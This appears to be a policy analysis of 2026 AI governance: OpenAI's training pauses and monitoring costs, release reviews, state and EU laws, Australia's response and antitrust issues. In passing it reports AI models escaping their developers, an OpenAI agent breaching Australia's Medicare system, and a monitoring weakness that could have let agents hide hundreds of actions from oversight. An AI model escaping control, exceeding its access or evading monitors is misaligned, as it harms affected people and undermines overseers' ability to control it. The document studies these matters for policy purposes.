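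Anthropic faced the same worried public as OpenAI and, by 北京商报's account, disclosed three escapes by its own models in July and August. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. 北京商报 adds that Anthropic later paused some non-essential training, which is unconfirmed. If general public anger had been the main cause of OpenAI's pause, we would expect both companies to have paused in August. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's incident drew far more attention. Still, the evidence suggests that OpenAI paused mainly because of internal alarm, while outside pressure probably affected how much it said in public.

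A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this, Reuters reported. In November, the company began letting METR and three other groups assess its models and monitoring from inside, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessments could make it easier for outsiders to check a future decision to resume training.

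### How much time the pauses cost

The September halt lasted at most 11 days, about a tenth of a 3.6-month doubling time. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped during that time, its best model's time horizon would have ended up about 7% shorter than expected. Including the two weeks announced in August would bring the total to 25 days and make the horizon about 15% shorter than expected.

Both figures are probably too high, because the August pause covered only one kind of training and staff could work on algorithms, data and less capable models in both periods. The largest planned run may have lost more time. If it stayed on hold from 18 August to 1 October, it started at least six weeks late.

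The field as a whole lost less time than OpenAI did. When the leading company pauses, its rivals keep working, so the pause can delay the world's best model by no more than the company's lead. An 11-day pause would have delayed the frontier by five days if OpenAI had been five days ahead, and not at all if it had been behind. METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time came out in November, after both pauses, but a delay this short would be hard to see in its data.

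OpenAI's new monitoring could cost about as much as the pauses. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work and its budget were fixed, a sixth of its computing power would go to monitoring. Suppose, as in the data centre example, that computing power normally grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold:

delay = ln(1.2) ÷ ln(3.75 × 6) ≈ 0.06 years, or about three weeks

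The real delay is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the work. But the delay persists for as long as the monitoring continues, whereas a company can partly catch up after a pause. OpenAI also acknowledged that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were.

By mid-October Astra, the model whose abilities had helped to slow OpenAI down in August, was its flagship product.

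### Washington turns to reviewing releases

On his first day back in office in 2025, Donald Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had required safety testing of AI models. In the spring of 2026, his officials began discussing a government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability officials considered a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. The article describes the backlash against data centres as a growing political problem for Trump, but not as the reason for the new policy.

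Officials were therefore reacting mainly to what a model could do, before it had caused a disaster. In the Plan A scenario, moments like this persuade the American government to limit AI development, but in 2026 they led to a voluntary system. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an executive order in June letting companies submit models for government testing, with a 30-day review period. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the order, thought it was preparing the way for a licensing system.

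The government soon used compulsion as well, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Ghaffary and Curran (2026), in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*. Anthropic objected that the government's evidence did not justify what amounted to a recall, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that authorities should be able to block the release of unsafe models. Access returned after several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Nolan reports.

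These orders were among the toughest government limits on AI that year, but they applied to release, so Anthropic could continue training. It may even have had more computing power for research, because the chips that had served the two models to customers were now free, although lost sales would have offset some of that gain. An order that barred a company's own foreign staff from its models would be much more disruptive, because it would stop some researchers from doing their work.

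Reviewing only releases also gives companies a reason to keep strong models to themselves for longer. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted by Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

### Laws that require reports and audits

Several new laws and proposals deal specifically with frontier models. None of them makes a company get permission before it starts training.

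| Measure | Main requirement | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, passed by June 2026 | Outside audits of whether a developer follows its own framework | No |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft bill in Congress | Outside audits of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate | Not as drafted, but possibly if auditors' findings become binding |
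| Trump's June executive order | Voluntary government testing | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, a safety policy and incident reports for the most capable models sold in the EU | Not directly, but the European Commission can restrict sales |
| Planned Australian law | Security duties, independent checks and rapid notice of incidents | No such power announced |

SB 53 can give voluntary promises some legal force, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. If the framework says the company will halt development at a critical level of risk, continuing would break the law. Fortune notes that the EU also requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind. But companies write these policies themselves and can revise them, as OpenAI said in August it would.

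The laws may also miss some of the models they are meant to cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. Anthropic's chief science officer says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that compute threshold. A developer with even one larger model must still publish a framework, but California's rules may not cover every model that advances the frontier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's voluntary safety policy does not depend on compute thresholds, so it can apply to a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

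Reporting deadlines have a similar gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. OpenAI took 29 days to warn Australia after recording the Medicare breach, but the breach did so little direct harm that it might not have counted as critical under either law.

The federal bill could go furthest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and have it license private auditors. As drafted, companies could ignore the auditors' advice. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the final version would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor could then, in principle, make a company stop training,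 which would be close to requiring a private firm's permission to train.

In return, the draft would block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate "deployment", or how people use AI, but could not slow the research. In June the bill seemed unlikely to pass, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

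The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. By June, the Commission had appointed a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but it has little direct control over a company that trains in the United States. Its influence on research therefore depends on how much that company needs European customers. A developer could also keep using a model internally after withdrawing it from Europe.

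### Australia and the Federal Trade Commission

Australia had planned an AI law before its government knew about the Medicare breach. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI, with legislation due early in 2027, according to Sinha and Maguire's *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (2026). After the breach became public, the government considered making companies report such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

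By November the plan included a dedicated regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breached their safety duties, refused independent checks or were slow to report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Albanese calling the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor. A shocking event strengthened a law that politicians were already preparing, as with thalidomide in 1962.

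Australia's standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to AP's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia cannot stop a training run in another country, and few companies would change their research plans to keep access to such a small market.

A government review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could still affect how companies do research. It would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The Medicare agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public product, so a law that covered only models on sale would not have applied to it. The threat of prosecution might lead developers to cut training systems off from the internet, as OpenAI did after the September incident. That would slow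 some experiments without forbidding them.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is using its existing powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

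The FTC is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, so a likely target would be a company that promised more safety than it delivered. A subpoena does not stop a training run, but Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The investigation may also make companies more careful about what they promise, which would weaken any law that relies on enforcing those promises.

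### The industry's own calls for restraint

Some of the strongest calls for a slower pace came from AI companies. In June, just after filing to go public, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A few days later, OpenAI's leaders called for an international organisation to coordinate efforts against catastrophic risk.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

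The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down later, but it does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Experts explained that a company that slows down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral body to hold everyone to the same rules. OpenAI did pause alone within weeks, but only for 11 days, which put much less at risk than a year-long pause would.

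OpenAI's position hardened during the autumn. In September it said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, with OpenAI itself granting permission at both stages.

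On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

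perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the number. Companies can calculate perplexity for any model with little computing power, which makes it attractive for a shared rule.

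Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that the measure would work well. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of text, so a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models.

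### An antitrust suit and a wavering president

Any joint limit also faces a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). On this theory, a joint slowdown resembles a cartel because customers get worse products than they would under competition.

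Antitrust law makes it legally risky for rivals to agree to slow down together without legislation. It does not normally stop a company from pausing alone, as OpenAI did later that month, and it would not prevent Congress from imposing a limit on everyone. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make discussions legally safer, but companies would probably want more protection before agreeing to delay a valuable product.

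Trump could make such an agreement easier, but his public statements have varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that "they" wanted to stop its progress because it was "leading China by a lot", Condon reports. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

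These remarks are less contradictory than they sound, because Trump accepts some control over what AI systems do as long as the United States keeps its lead. The June orders fit that position. They restricted who could use new models while developers kept training better ones. An agreement with China could in theory limit training without changing who was ahead, but the one Trump made with Xi covered only information and safety.
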